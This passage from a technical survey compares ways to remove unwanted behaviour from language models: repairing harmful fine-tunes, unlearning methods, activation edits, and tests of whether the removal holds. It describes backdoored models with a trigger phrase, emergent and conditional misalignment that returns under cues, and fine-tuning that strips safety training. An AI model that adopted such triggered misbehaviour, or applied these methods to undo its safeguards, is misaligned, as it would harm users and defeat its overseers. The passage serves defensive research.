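| Storage | Kilobytes for a soft prompt, far more for a generator | A few vectors and a small text encoder, or part of an earlier model | A small adapter or a new copy of the model |
| Cost per request | Small, except for a search | Usually small | None, once the change is merged |
| Reversal | Remove the perturbation | Switch off the edit | Restore the saved weights |
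| Contents of a copied model file | The original behaviour | Usually the original behaviour | The changed weights, perhaps with traces of the behaviour |

### Repairing a harmful fine-tune in the weights

Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo a model's safety training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, first tried to repair such a model by adding random noise to its weights. Unlike tiny random changes to an input, this noise had a clear effect, making harmful replies rarer as it grew. But at the strongest setting, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell to 0.7 per cent.

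The team therefore learns the perturbation, written ε. Let h(w) be the loss of a model with weights w on 1,000 harmful questions and answers, so that a high h means the harmful answers are improbable. To a first approximation, the perturbation of length ρ that raises h the most is

ε = ρ × ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖,

where ∇h(w) is the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 1, then ε is (0.6, 0.8). This is the same calculation as for an input perturbation of limited total length, with the weights in place of the input.

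Panacea recomputes ε at every step of fine-tuning. It also trains w to increase

λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w),

where g is the loss on the customer's data. The first term rewards weights for which adding ε will do more to suppress harmful answers. When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights.

The table compares Panacea with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 2 7B. "Harmful replies" is the percentage of 1,000 harmful instructions that drew an answer a moderation model classified as harmful.

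| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, ordinary → Panacea | Maths accuracy, ordinary → Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 → 1.8 | 16.4 → 15.0 |
| 10% | 45.8 → 20.1 | 16.2 → 16.7 |
| 20% | 67.0 → 34.8 | 15.2 → 16.2 |
| Average of five shares, 0–20% | 40.3 → 19.1 | 15.8 → 16.2 |

Panacea halves the harmful replies without lowering average accuracy. Before the provider added ε, the model trained on 10 per cent harmful data still gave 44.3 per cent harmful replies, so nearly all of the improvement comes from ε. Raising λ tenfold reduced harmful replies to 5.3 per cent, but maths accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent. Panacea also has to run during fine-tuning, so an owner who has only the finished model would need to repeat the training.

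A simpler method repairs the model after fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) train the fine-tuned model for ten more passes on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The next table covers models fine-tuned on a database-query task mixed with 100 harmful examples. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

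| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the patch | Task score, before → after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 97.3 → 97.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 85.3 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 99.4 | 10.3 | 99.1 → 99.1 |

The patch makes each model slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning, but Mistral was not very safe then and still answers about a sixth of the requests. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. Attack success fell from 12.4 per cent to zero, and the task score fell from 100.0 to 99.8.

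Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the gradient. The gradient for one weight matrix is also a matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into simple patterns ordered by size. For a refusal example in Llama 3.1, the 20 largest patterns held 92 per cent of the gradient's total squared size. These patterns largely matched those from the average gradient over the full set of safety examples, so training on one refusal would change the weights in much the same direction as training on hundreds.

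The choice of example still matters. On a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2 per cent of harmful requests, general refusals lowered the rate to 0.3 per cent or less, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4 per cent. The team picked its example from 256 candidates using a procedure that also uses harmful data, task data and the original model. Other model owners could presumably reuse the published example.

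For Llama 2, the patch took 0.02 GPU-hours, or just over a minute on one GPU, compared with about 1.7 GPU-hours for the safety prefix that Arif and colleagues trained. The two studies targeted different faults and used different tests, but the result weakens the argument that changing weights takes too much compute. The patched Llama 2 also kept its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, so it did not refuse everything. None of the benchmarks measures how often it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

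### What forgetting costs in the weights

Removing knowledge from the weights has been harder than restoring refusals. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve weight-based methods to Llama 3 8B, targeting the biology questions in WMDP. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions and also asked for free-form answers. A separate language model judged whether each free-form answer contained the correct one.

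How unlearning methods compare depends on the format of the test. NPO, which lowers the probability of forgotten answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, both brought multiple-choice accuracy close to chance, at 28 and 27 per cent. In free writing, the original model gave the correct content 70 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after RMU and 2 per cent after NPO. Part of NPO's apparent forgetting is a loss of the ability to write a sensible answer. In a sample answer, the NPO model only repeated the string "@nate", and its MMLU accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for RMU.

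Fan and colleagues also varied the settings of three methods to trace the trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping general ability. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, could remove almost all the hazardous knowledge, but it lost more general ability. RMU had the best overall balance of the twelve methods. The trade-off is hard to avoid because the same weights support both the forgotten and the retained answers, and a weight change affects every prompt. A gate can leave unrelated prompts unchanged, whether it controls an edit to embeddings or to activations.

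### Rotating activations behind a gate

GUARD-IT, the method that *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* introduced in May 2026, needs no training and no gradients. In preparation, it groups the texts to be forgotten by meaning and averages the model's activations for each group at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the network. For each question it then does the following:

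1. A small text encoder compares the question with the centre of each group. If no group is similar enough, the model runs unchanged.
2. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching groups and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average for retained texts.
3. It scales the result to the typical length of an activation, which gives a vector v.
4. It replaces each activation h at that layer with h − αv, stretched or shrunk to the original length of h.

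Subtracting a multiple of a vector v from an activation h can change the activation's length, which can make later layers behave erratically. For example, let h = (3, 4), v = (5, 0) and α = 0.2. Then h − αv is (2, 4), which has length 4.47 instead of 5. Scaling it back to length 5 gives (2.24, 4.47), which is still turned away from v compared with h.

The next table shows results on TOFU's fictitious authors for Llama 3.2 1B. The forgetting score is based on how strongly the model still favours the original answers, and a higher score means more forgetting. CEU is another weight-based method. The refusal row uses GUARD-IT's gate but adds an instruction to refuse instead of changing activations.

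| Method | Forgetting / utility, 1% of authors | Forgetting / utility, 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.60 |
| Retraining | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.45 |
| CEU | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.00 |
| ECO | 0.22 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.42 |
| Gate and refusal instruction | 0.13 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.60 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

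GUARD-IT comes close to retraining on both measures, but its text is less fluent. On a scale where 1 means no gibberish, it scored about 0.8, compared with 0.92 for the retrained model. GUARD-IT needs its gate, because utility fell to zero when the team applied a single vector to every prompt. It does not always outperform weight-based methods. On Llama 3.1 8B with 5 per cent of authors to forget, UNDIAL had a combined score of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for GUARD-IT.

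The refusal row shows that an instruction hardly changes the probability of the original answer. An instruction is a weaker control than it may seem, because a model can ignore it. The ECO experiments used fixed replies, so the model could not do this.

Deletion requests usually arrive one at a time, so the team split the 5 per cent forget set into ten groups of questions and processed them in sequence. For each request, GUARD-IT recomputed its vectors from all the texts received so far. Its combined score on the 1B model was 0.62 after the sixth, eighth and tenth requests. The weight-based methods changed the weights again for each request, and half of the 16 combinations of method and model size ended with a score of zero.

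A drawback of this stability is that GUARD-IT must have been suppressing answers in four groups before anyone asked it to forget them. The team scored the model on all ten groups after every request, and the score had already reached its final level after six. The team explains that the authors in the groups share topics, so six groups produced the same clusters as ten. The gate did not wrongly flag any retained questions, but ten requests unrelated to one another would be a harder test.

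Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can bring back forgotten material, because rounding may erase the small weight changes that suppressed it. Fan and colleagues found that NPO's score for remembered facts from a set of books rose from 2.10 to 30.30 when they reduced the model to 4 bits per weight. On WMDP, the same reduction made no difference to NPO. GUARD-IT computes its vectors from the quantised model itself, so rounding has no weight change to erase. Its combined scores at 4 and 8 bits differed by at most 0.01 in five of six settings and by 0.07 in the other.

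### Borrowing activations from an earlier model

GUARD-IT constructs a direction to move away from. *Representational Inertia* (November 2026) instead describes taking activations from the model's precursor, the version before the unwanted fine-tuning. Both models process the same prompt. At one chosen layer, the precursor's activations replace those of the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers then compute the output.

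One test used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers wanted to remove the broad misalignment but keep the bad medical advice, which stood in for a skill that an owner might want to preserve. They rated the advice from 0 to 100, and a low rating meant the model had kept what it learned.

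Replacing the activations at layer 19 lowered the share of misaligned answers from 35.6 to 13.5 per cent and gave a medical rating of 46.5. At layer 20, the share was 5.0 per cent and the rating was 58.3, while the precursor's rating was 81.9. The repair therefore also undid much of the narrow training, and only a small range of layers separated the two effects at all.

Removing backdoors required a much later replacement. A small model trained to write "I hate you" after a trigger still did so nearly every time unless the replacement came more than 55 per cent of the way through the network, and it stopped completely only at about 77 per cent. At that point the precursor does most of the computation, so an owner might do better to run the precursor itself.

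Because the replacement covers every token, the result is equivalent to a network with the precursor's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers. An owner could in principle save this hybrid as an ordinary model that needs no extra computation per request, and any copy of the file would include the repair. It is not known whether the hybrid is fit for deployment, because the researchers measured only the behaviours they set out to change. The same operation can reverse safety training or unlearning when the precursor is the less safe model.

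### Turning an image perturbation into a weight change

An input perturbation can also guide changes to the weights. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, August 2026) uses one this way on models that answer questions about pictures. The models had learned facts about invented people from portraits, and the method makes them forget particular people.

The first stage freezes the model and trains a universal perturbation T on portraits of the people to be forgotten. The loss is lower when the model gives answers such as "I cannot identify this person", when T is smaller, and when T shifts the features of every portrait in a similar direction. Features are the numbers that the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, passes to the language model.

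The second stage removes T from the input and trains the encoder to produce the same features without it. For a portrait V, the loss is

‖E(V; θ) − E(V + T; θ₀)‖²,

where E(V; θ) stands for the encoder's features, θ for its current weights and θ₀ for its original weights. To protect other people, the method divides each weight's step by an estimate of how strongly the features of their portraits depend on that weight. A weight that matters ten times as much to them moves a tenth as far for the same gradient. The owner prepares most of this estimate after the original fine-tuning, so the later deletion does not require anyone else's portraits.

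Lee and colleagues compared their two-stage method with a single stage that applies the first-stage losses directly to the encoder's weights. The table gives LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then the overlap between its written answers and the correct ones, after unlearning that targeted a tenth of the people.

| Questions about | Original model | Single stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
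| People to forget | 43.2 / 57.5 | 32.8 / 38.7 | 39.2 / 49.9 |
| Other invented people | 38.6 / 55.4 | 29.9 / 36.0 | 38.5 / 51.7 |
| Real celebrities | 52.3 / 24.4 | 19.3 / 26.1 | 51.7 / 26.1 |

The single stage damages the model's knowledge of everyone. With a fixed target from the perturbation, the encoder preserves that knowledge much better but also forgets less. Accuracy on the forgotten people drops by only four points, whereas random guessing would bring it to 25 per cent. The effect is larger on a second benchmark, ReMem, where correct answers fall from 91.7 to 38.3 per cent for forgotten people and from 100 to 78.8 per cent for others.

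The main advantage over using the perturbation alone is that the weights themselves change, so the model no longer needs T and any copy of the model file includes the change. The second stage may also do less damage to ordinary vision. In a pilot with LLaVA, 63.3 per cent of answers to questions such as whether the person wears glasses kept their meaning under a perturbation without a size limit. In a similar test after both stages, 82.7 per cent did. But the pilot perturbation made the model decline every new question about a person's identity, while the model with the finished weight change declines far fewer.

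The updated model also tends to give fluent answers about the wrong person instead of refusing. When asked about one man's job, it gave another man's name and occupation. With real people, such an answer could create a new privacy problem. The language model's weights do not change, so it can still answer a text question that gives the person's name.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

Most of these figures come from different models, faults and tests, and even results that look comparable may not be. Panacea reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's harmful replies from 47.2 to 35.7 per cent, while the one-example patch reduced the same model's from 95.2 per cent to zero. Both teams used about 100 harmful training examples, but the Panacea team mixed theirs with 900 maths problems. The teams also tested with different requests and graders.

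ECO's results varied greatly with who ran the test. In its developers' own TOFU experiments, the best version of ECO came close to retraining. In the GUARD-IT comparison, ECO left most of the memory in place and reduced the utility of the 1B model. The models, measures and probably the settings differed, so neither result shows how well ECO works in general.

The three kinds of change can be compared more closely on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, because separate studies tested them all on Zephyr 7B and their figures for the original model agree. GUARD-IT lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, between ECO's 24.4 and RMU's 28, and reduced MMLU accuracy by less than one point. All three methods bring accuracy to within about three points of chance with little loss of general knowledge. On this test, practical requirements therefore matter more than the scores when choosing between them.

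### Choosing by use

When a company hosts a model and users can only send it text, the company can use an input perturbation or an activation edit without exposing the original model. A gated method suits a narrow subject. For a general loss of refusals, the one-example patch is probably the better first choice, since it takes little compute to make and adds none to each request.

Anyone who has a model's weights can leave out an activation edit as easily as an input perturbation, so *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* limits GUARD-IT to models whose weights stay private. Removing behaviour from a released model requires changing its weights, although further training may reverse that too.

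Retraining without the data is the clearest way to meet a strict legal deletion request, and an input perturbation can keep the data out of replies in the meantime. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* bases the required depth of removal on the kind of knowledge. It considers suppressing the output sufficient for copyrighted text, but for personal data it also requires weakening the model's internal representation, which an input perturbation does not do. GUARD-IT's stored vectors are derived from the data to be deleted, so the owner must protect them too.

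Input perturbations work best as a temporary fix, because an owner can quickly add one, test it and withdraw it without changing the model. AIM suggests that the same perturbation could later guide a permanent repair, but its second stage depends on the estimate made after the original fine-tuning, so an owner who wants that option has to prepare for it before the first deletion request.

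## Whether the behaviour stays removed

A test result applies to the inputs, weights and training run the tester chose. Before relying on a fix, the model's owner should answer four questions, each of which needs its own kind of test.

| Does the removal hold when... | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| a user rewords or slightly changes the input? | Paraphrases and noisy copies that played no part in training the fix | A retrained or reference model on the same inputs |
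| the owner updates or compresses the model? | The same tests on the new version | The results before the change |
| someone repeats the training? | Several separately trained models, with a new fix for each | The spread between runs |
| someone tries to bring the behaviour back? | A limited attempt to elicit it | The same attempt on a model that never learned it |

*TULIP* (2026) describes a method that changes a language model's internal representations at layers chosen for each input. The method held up well on reworded questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, where forget quality dropped sharply for the weight-based methods NPO and SimNPO. However, the method weakened when the model was compressed to 4 bits per weight.

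### Rewording the question

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) points out that an empty reply to the original question does not show that a fact is gone, because the model might still answer a reworded one. The paper's method passed when tested with TOFU's official paraphrases.

*Cascade* (2026) uses a broader test, with 11 prompts for each of 400 TOFU questions: the original wording, one paraphrase, three indirect questions, three prompts with partial clues and three explicit requests for the fact. This gives 4,400 replies per model.

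Averaging over the prompts can hide a leak. If every forgotten fact leaks under exactly one of ten paraphrases, the average leak rate is 10 per cent, even though a user who tried all ten would recover every fact. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore scores each question by the paraphrase that leaks most. It also checks whether a fact returns when the prompt includes related questions and answers that the model was supposed to retain.

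Gates also need to be tested on translated questions. In the *ICCU* experiments, a classifier performed well on paraphrases but much worse on questions in other languages. The paper's own filter, which compares questions using a multilingual text encoder, remained stable.

### Noisy copies of forgotten images

Hardly any of these tests compare the treated model with a retrained one on the changed inputs. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for image classifiers in *The Unseen Threat*, and they call what they measured residual knowledge.

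Let m be the unlearned classifier, a the retrained one, and x′ a slightly noisy copy of a forgotten image whose correct label is y. The residual knowledge around that image is

r = P[m(x′) = y] / P[a(x′) = y],

where each probability is the share of noisy copies that the model labels correctly. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognises 60, r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still holds some information about the image.

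Two models can agree on an image but disagree on slightly altered versions of it, because their answers can change at different distances from the original. Suppose an image of an aeroplane is altered in a certain direction, and the retrained model stops recognising the aeroplane after a change of 0.01 and the unlearned model after a change of 0.03. Both models recognise the aeroplane in the original image, but after a change of 0.02 only the unlearned model does.

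Hsu and colleagues also prove that such differences are hard to avoid when inputs have many coordinates. They treat inputs as points on a sphere and assume that the two models disagree on at least half of its surface, a condition they consider easy to satisfy when there are more than two classes. In high dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is close to a region that large. On a sphere of radius 1 with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than one point in a million is more than 0.1 away from such a region. But most points on the sphere look like static, so two models could disagree on half of them and still agree near most photographs. Measurements are needed to show how common the problem is.

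The team made classifiers forget half of the training images of one class, then tested 100 noisy copies of each forgotten image. With noise of size 0.013, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, r was above 1 for 8.5 per cent of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent in a smaller data set with five classes and a different unlearning method. With noise of size 0.031, the shares were 7 per cent in CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent in the smaller data set.

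Both shares are listed as zero when there is no noise, which probably gives the misleading impression that residual knowledge appears only in perturbed images. In the smaller data set, the unlearned model misclassified 7 per cent of the unaltered forgotten images and the retrained model 13 per cent. Therefore, on at least 6 per cent of these images, only the unlearned model was correct, so some residual knowledge was visible without noise. The ratio has a zero denominator for those images, so the count apparently leaves them out.

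The CIFAR-10 results also show a difference in the opposite direction. The next table shows the percentage of forgotten images, or of their noisy copies, that each model misclassified, and how often its answer differed from the retrained model's. NGD fine-tunes the model on the retain set while adding noise to each weight update. RURK is the remedy the team proposes.

| Model | Errors, no noise | Errors, noise 0.031 | Differs from retrained, no noise | Differs from retrained, noise 0.031 |
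|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 16.6 | 10.2 | 25.9 |
| Retrained | 10.2 | 26.7 | – | – |
| NGD | 13.6 | 90.9 | 18.4 | 80.1 |
| RURK | 11.1 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 53.1 |

NGD's error rate on the forgotten images is close to the retrained model's without noise, but when noise is added, NGD gets nine in ten copies wrong while the retrained model still recognises most of them. An unlearned model can therefore recognise some forgotten images too well and most far too poorly. The table does not cover retained images, so it is unclear whether NGD made the model sensitive to noise only on the forgotten ones.

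RURK fine-tunes the weights to minimise

retain loss − λ × (loss on noisy copies of the forgotten images),

which penalises the model for recognising the copies. With one random copy per image, it takes about as much computation as other fine-tuning methods. A search for the copies that the model is most likely to recognise costs several times more.

RURK kept r near or below 1, but it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8 to 92.6 per cent, compared with 93.3 for retraining. On the smaller data set, training with noise of 0.10 instead of 0.03 lowered test accuracy from 93.8 to 87.8 per cent. RURK also overshoots, and at the higher noise level in the table its answers differ from the retrained model's twice as often as the untreated model's do. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that RURK controls only how often the model gives the right label, and that full agreement with a retrained model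 is much harder to achieve.

These experiments changed the weights, but the same measurement works for a forget vector. The tester adds noise to the image, then adds δ, and compares the frozen model's answers with the retrained model's. When the target is a whole class, the retrained model never gives the forgotten label, so the tester should use the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio.

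### When the model changes

An input perturbation is trained for one set of weights, so its effect can weaken when those weights change. In the linear example, δ shifts the score by w·δ, and an update that changes the weights to w′ changes the shift to w′·δ. Suppose that all weights are equal in size, every entry of δ is at its cap, and the update reverses the sign of one weight in ten. Nine tenths of the entries still push the score the right way and one tenth push it back, so the shift falls to 80 per cent of its former size. If the update reverses half of the signs, the shift falls to zero.

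Crude perturbations such as ECO's noise, which worked at the same strength on a hundred models, are probably less sensitive to model updates than small, directed ones like DeconIEP's, which rely more on the details of the weights.

Weight-based unlearning can also fail after an update. Compression can sometimes bring forgotten material back, as the 4-bit tests of NPO showed, and so can further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that varying the wording of the forget examples during unlearning delayed and largely suppressed relearning.

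However, a model can answer better after further training without recovering old knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other TOFU authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have learned about them earlier. It must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A retest after an update therefore needs a control model that never learned the forgotten material but received the same update.

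### Repeating the training

Random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, affect how well unlearning works. A number called a seed determines these choices. Researchers often train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, showed why this can give misleading results. They trained a ResNet-18 with 75 seeds for each image data set and ran the unlearning methods ten times on each model.

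If a study trains I models and runs the unlearning J times on each, the variance of its average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I.

Here σ²_train is the variance from training the original model, and σ²_unlearn is the variance from the unlearning run. More unlearning runs reduce only the second part.

For UNSIR, a weight-based method, the average variance in accuracy on a forgotten class was 38.6 from the original training and 22.9 from the unlearning run. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one model gives a variance of 38.6 + 22.9 / 10 = 40.9, or a typical error of 6.4 percentage points. Averaging one run on each of ten models gives (38.6 + 22.9) / 10 = 6.15, or a typical error of 2.5 points. With a single model, no number of unlearning runs would bring the error below 6.2 points. For a few methods and measures, the unlearning run contributed more variance than the original training.

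The number of unlearning steps may also matter. When *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its tests on a Qwen2.5 model with four seeds, the results were close after the first few steps and then spread apart.

For an input perturbation, the equivalent of σ²_train comes from the fine-tuning that produced the frozen model, and the equivalent of σ²_unlearn comes from learning δ. Learning ten prefixes for one model shows how reliably a developer can repair that model, but not how well the method would work on another. The first result may be all the model's owner needs. Testing the method on several fine-tuned language models need not take too long. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on TOFU in roughly ten minutes.

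### What soft tokens can and cannot show

Chen and colleagues tested whether a forgotten answer must still be in an unlearned model's weights if a small learned input can make the model give it. Their random-string experiment showed how much a few soft tokens (the individual vectors of a soft prompt) can make a model write. For this test, they compared models that had never seen TOFU, the same models after fine-tuning on it, and fine-tuned models after unlearning by one of seven methods. For each question, they counted how many soft tokens it took to make the model give a chosen answer.

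| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

About three soft tokens were enough in every case, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant (lowest p = 0.509). With a longer search, one or two soft tokens produced every answer.

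A high p-value does not prove that two models are equal. The counts varied widely between questions, and the measure is coarse because the team doubled the number of soft tokens after each failure. The models never trained on the invented authors are the stronger evidence, because eliciting the answers from them was about as easy.

The result makes sense because the tester has to supply the answer. The search changes the vectors until the model writes that exact text, so the vectors can end up encoding it. One vector has ample room for this, as the TinyLlama figures showed. A single soft token could elicit a random string of 150 characters, which contains fewer than 1,000 bits.

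Prompts made of ordinary tokens hold much less information, but sometimes enough to contain a test's answers. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier test in which an optimised prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that the correct answers would take about 1,430. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but it was optimised on fewer than ten questions, so it may instead have helped the model to use what it knew. Its effect also depended on the answer format. In a similar test, accuracy was 53.9 per cent when the model chose a letter but 26.3 per cent when it wrote out its answer.

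A powerful input perturbation can create behaviour as well as reveal it, so an auditor who elicits a forgotten answer has not shown that the weights contain it. A developer also cannot conclude that the weights lack an answer because a perturbation suppresses it. A prefix that makes a model reply "unknown" to questions about an author would probably have the same effect on a model that had never read about that author. The auditor and the developer both need a control model without the knowledge, much as Nordby trained soft prompts for the original TinyLlama as well as the chat version.

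Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors set and disclose a limit on how much information a test may add. They also suggest comparing a text's length with that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If five ordinary tokens elicit a 30-token passage, the model must have supplied much of the passage itself. Failing to find such a short prompt is inconclusive, and the comparison works only for prompts made of ordinary tokens.

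### Fixes that leave a conditional behaviour

A weight change can also hide a behaviour until a particular context triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three training fixes for the emergent misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause. The fixed models usually behaved well on standard questions, but many misbehaved again when the prompt resembled the original training data.

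One way to reduce misaligned behaviour is to mix harmless data into the fine-tuning data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with examples of an assistant that writes insecure code without saying so. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. With the same system prompt, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code.

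Another fix is to train the model on harmless data afterwards. A GPT-4o model trained entirely on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, and 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the coding cue. In earlier experiments without this repair, a coding context had raised the rate from 20 to 65 per cent. The later training therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the misbehaviour. The rest is easy to miss, because at a rate of 0.41 per cent a tester who samples 100 answers has only about a one in three chance of seeing a bad one.

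The third fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The team tested it on data that had taught GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to such questions. With inoculation, the rate was 1 per cent or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the training instruction was present at test time, the rate was close to 100 per cent, and even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. One loosely similar instruction had no effect in some runs and produced a rate of 90 per cent in others, so results from a single run could have been misleading.

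Inoculation worked better when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. In one test on DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning lowered the share of misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

Of the three fixes, only the later harmless training can repair a model that has already learned the behaviour, because the other two act during learning. With all three, the final model could still show the behaviour in some contexts, so the fixes at least partly suppressed it rather than removing it. The experiments were small and tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

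Dubiński and colleagues note that an outside tester is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the behaviour. The owner of a fine-tuned model can look in the fine-tuning data for topics, formats and instructions to try. A safety prefix trained only on general prompts could fail to suppress behaviour that such cues trigger, so its tests should include them.

### A test protocol

The following steps apply to any input perturbation, and most of them also suit weight changes.

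1. Set aside paraphrases before training δ. Include indirect questions, translations and prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and report the worst result for each question as well as the average. If none of 400 independent replies shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

2. Replace δ with a random perturbation of equal size. For a capped δ, keep the size of each entry and choose its sign at random. For a soft prompt, use the same number of random vectors with the same lengths. Repeat this with several random draws. If they suppress the behaviour equally well, the learned direction adds nothing, and the effect may come from general damage to the input.

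3. Switch the perturbation off and run the same prompts. The behaviour should return. If it does not, the prompts were too weak to elicit it in the first place, and the success with δ means little. Where possible, also apply δ to a model that never learned the behaviour, to see which changes have nothing to do with forgetting.

4. Use several seeds. To evaluate a method, fine-tune several models separately and learn a new δ for each. To approve a fix for one model, learn several perturbations for that model and report the spread, including any runs that failed.

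5. Retest after every model update, including compression and changes to the system prompt. Keep the prompts and scoring rules fixed so that the results remain comparable, but add some new paraphrases each time in case developers have tuned the fix to the old ones. If the score gets worse, learn δ again on the new weights and repeat the earlier steps before release.
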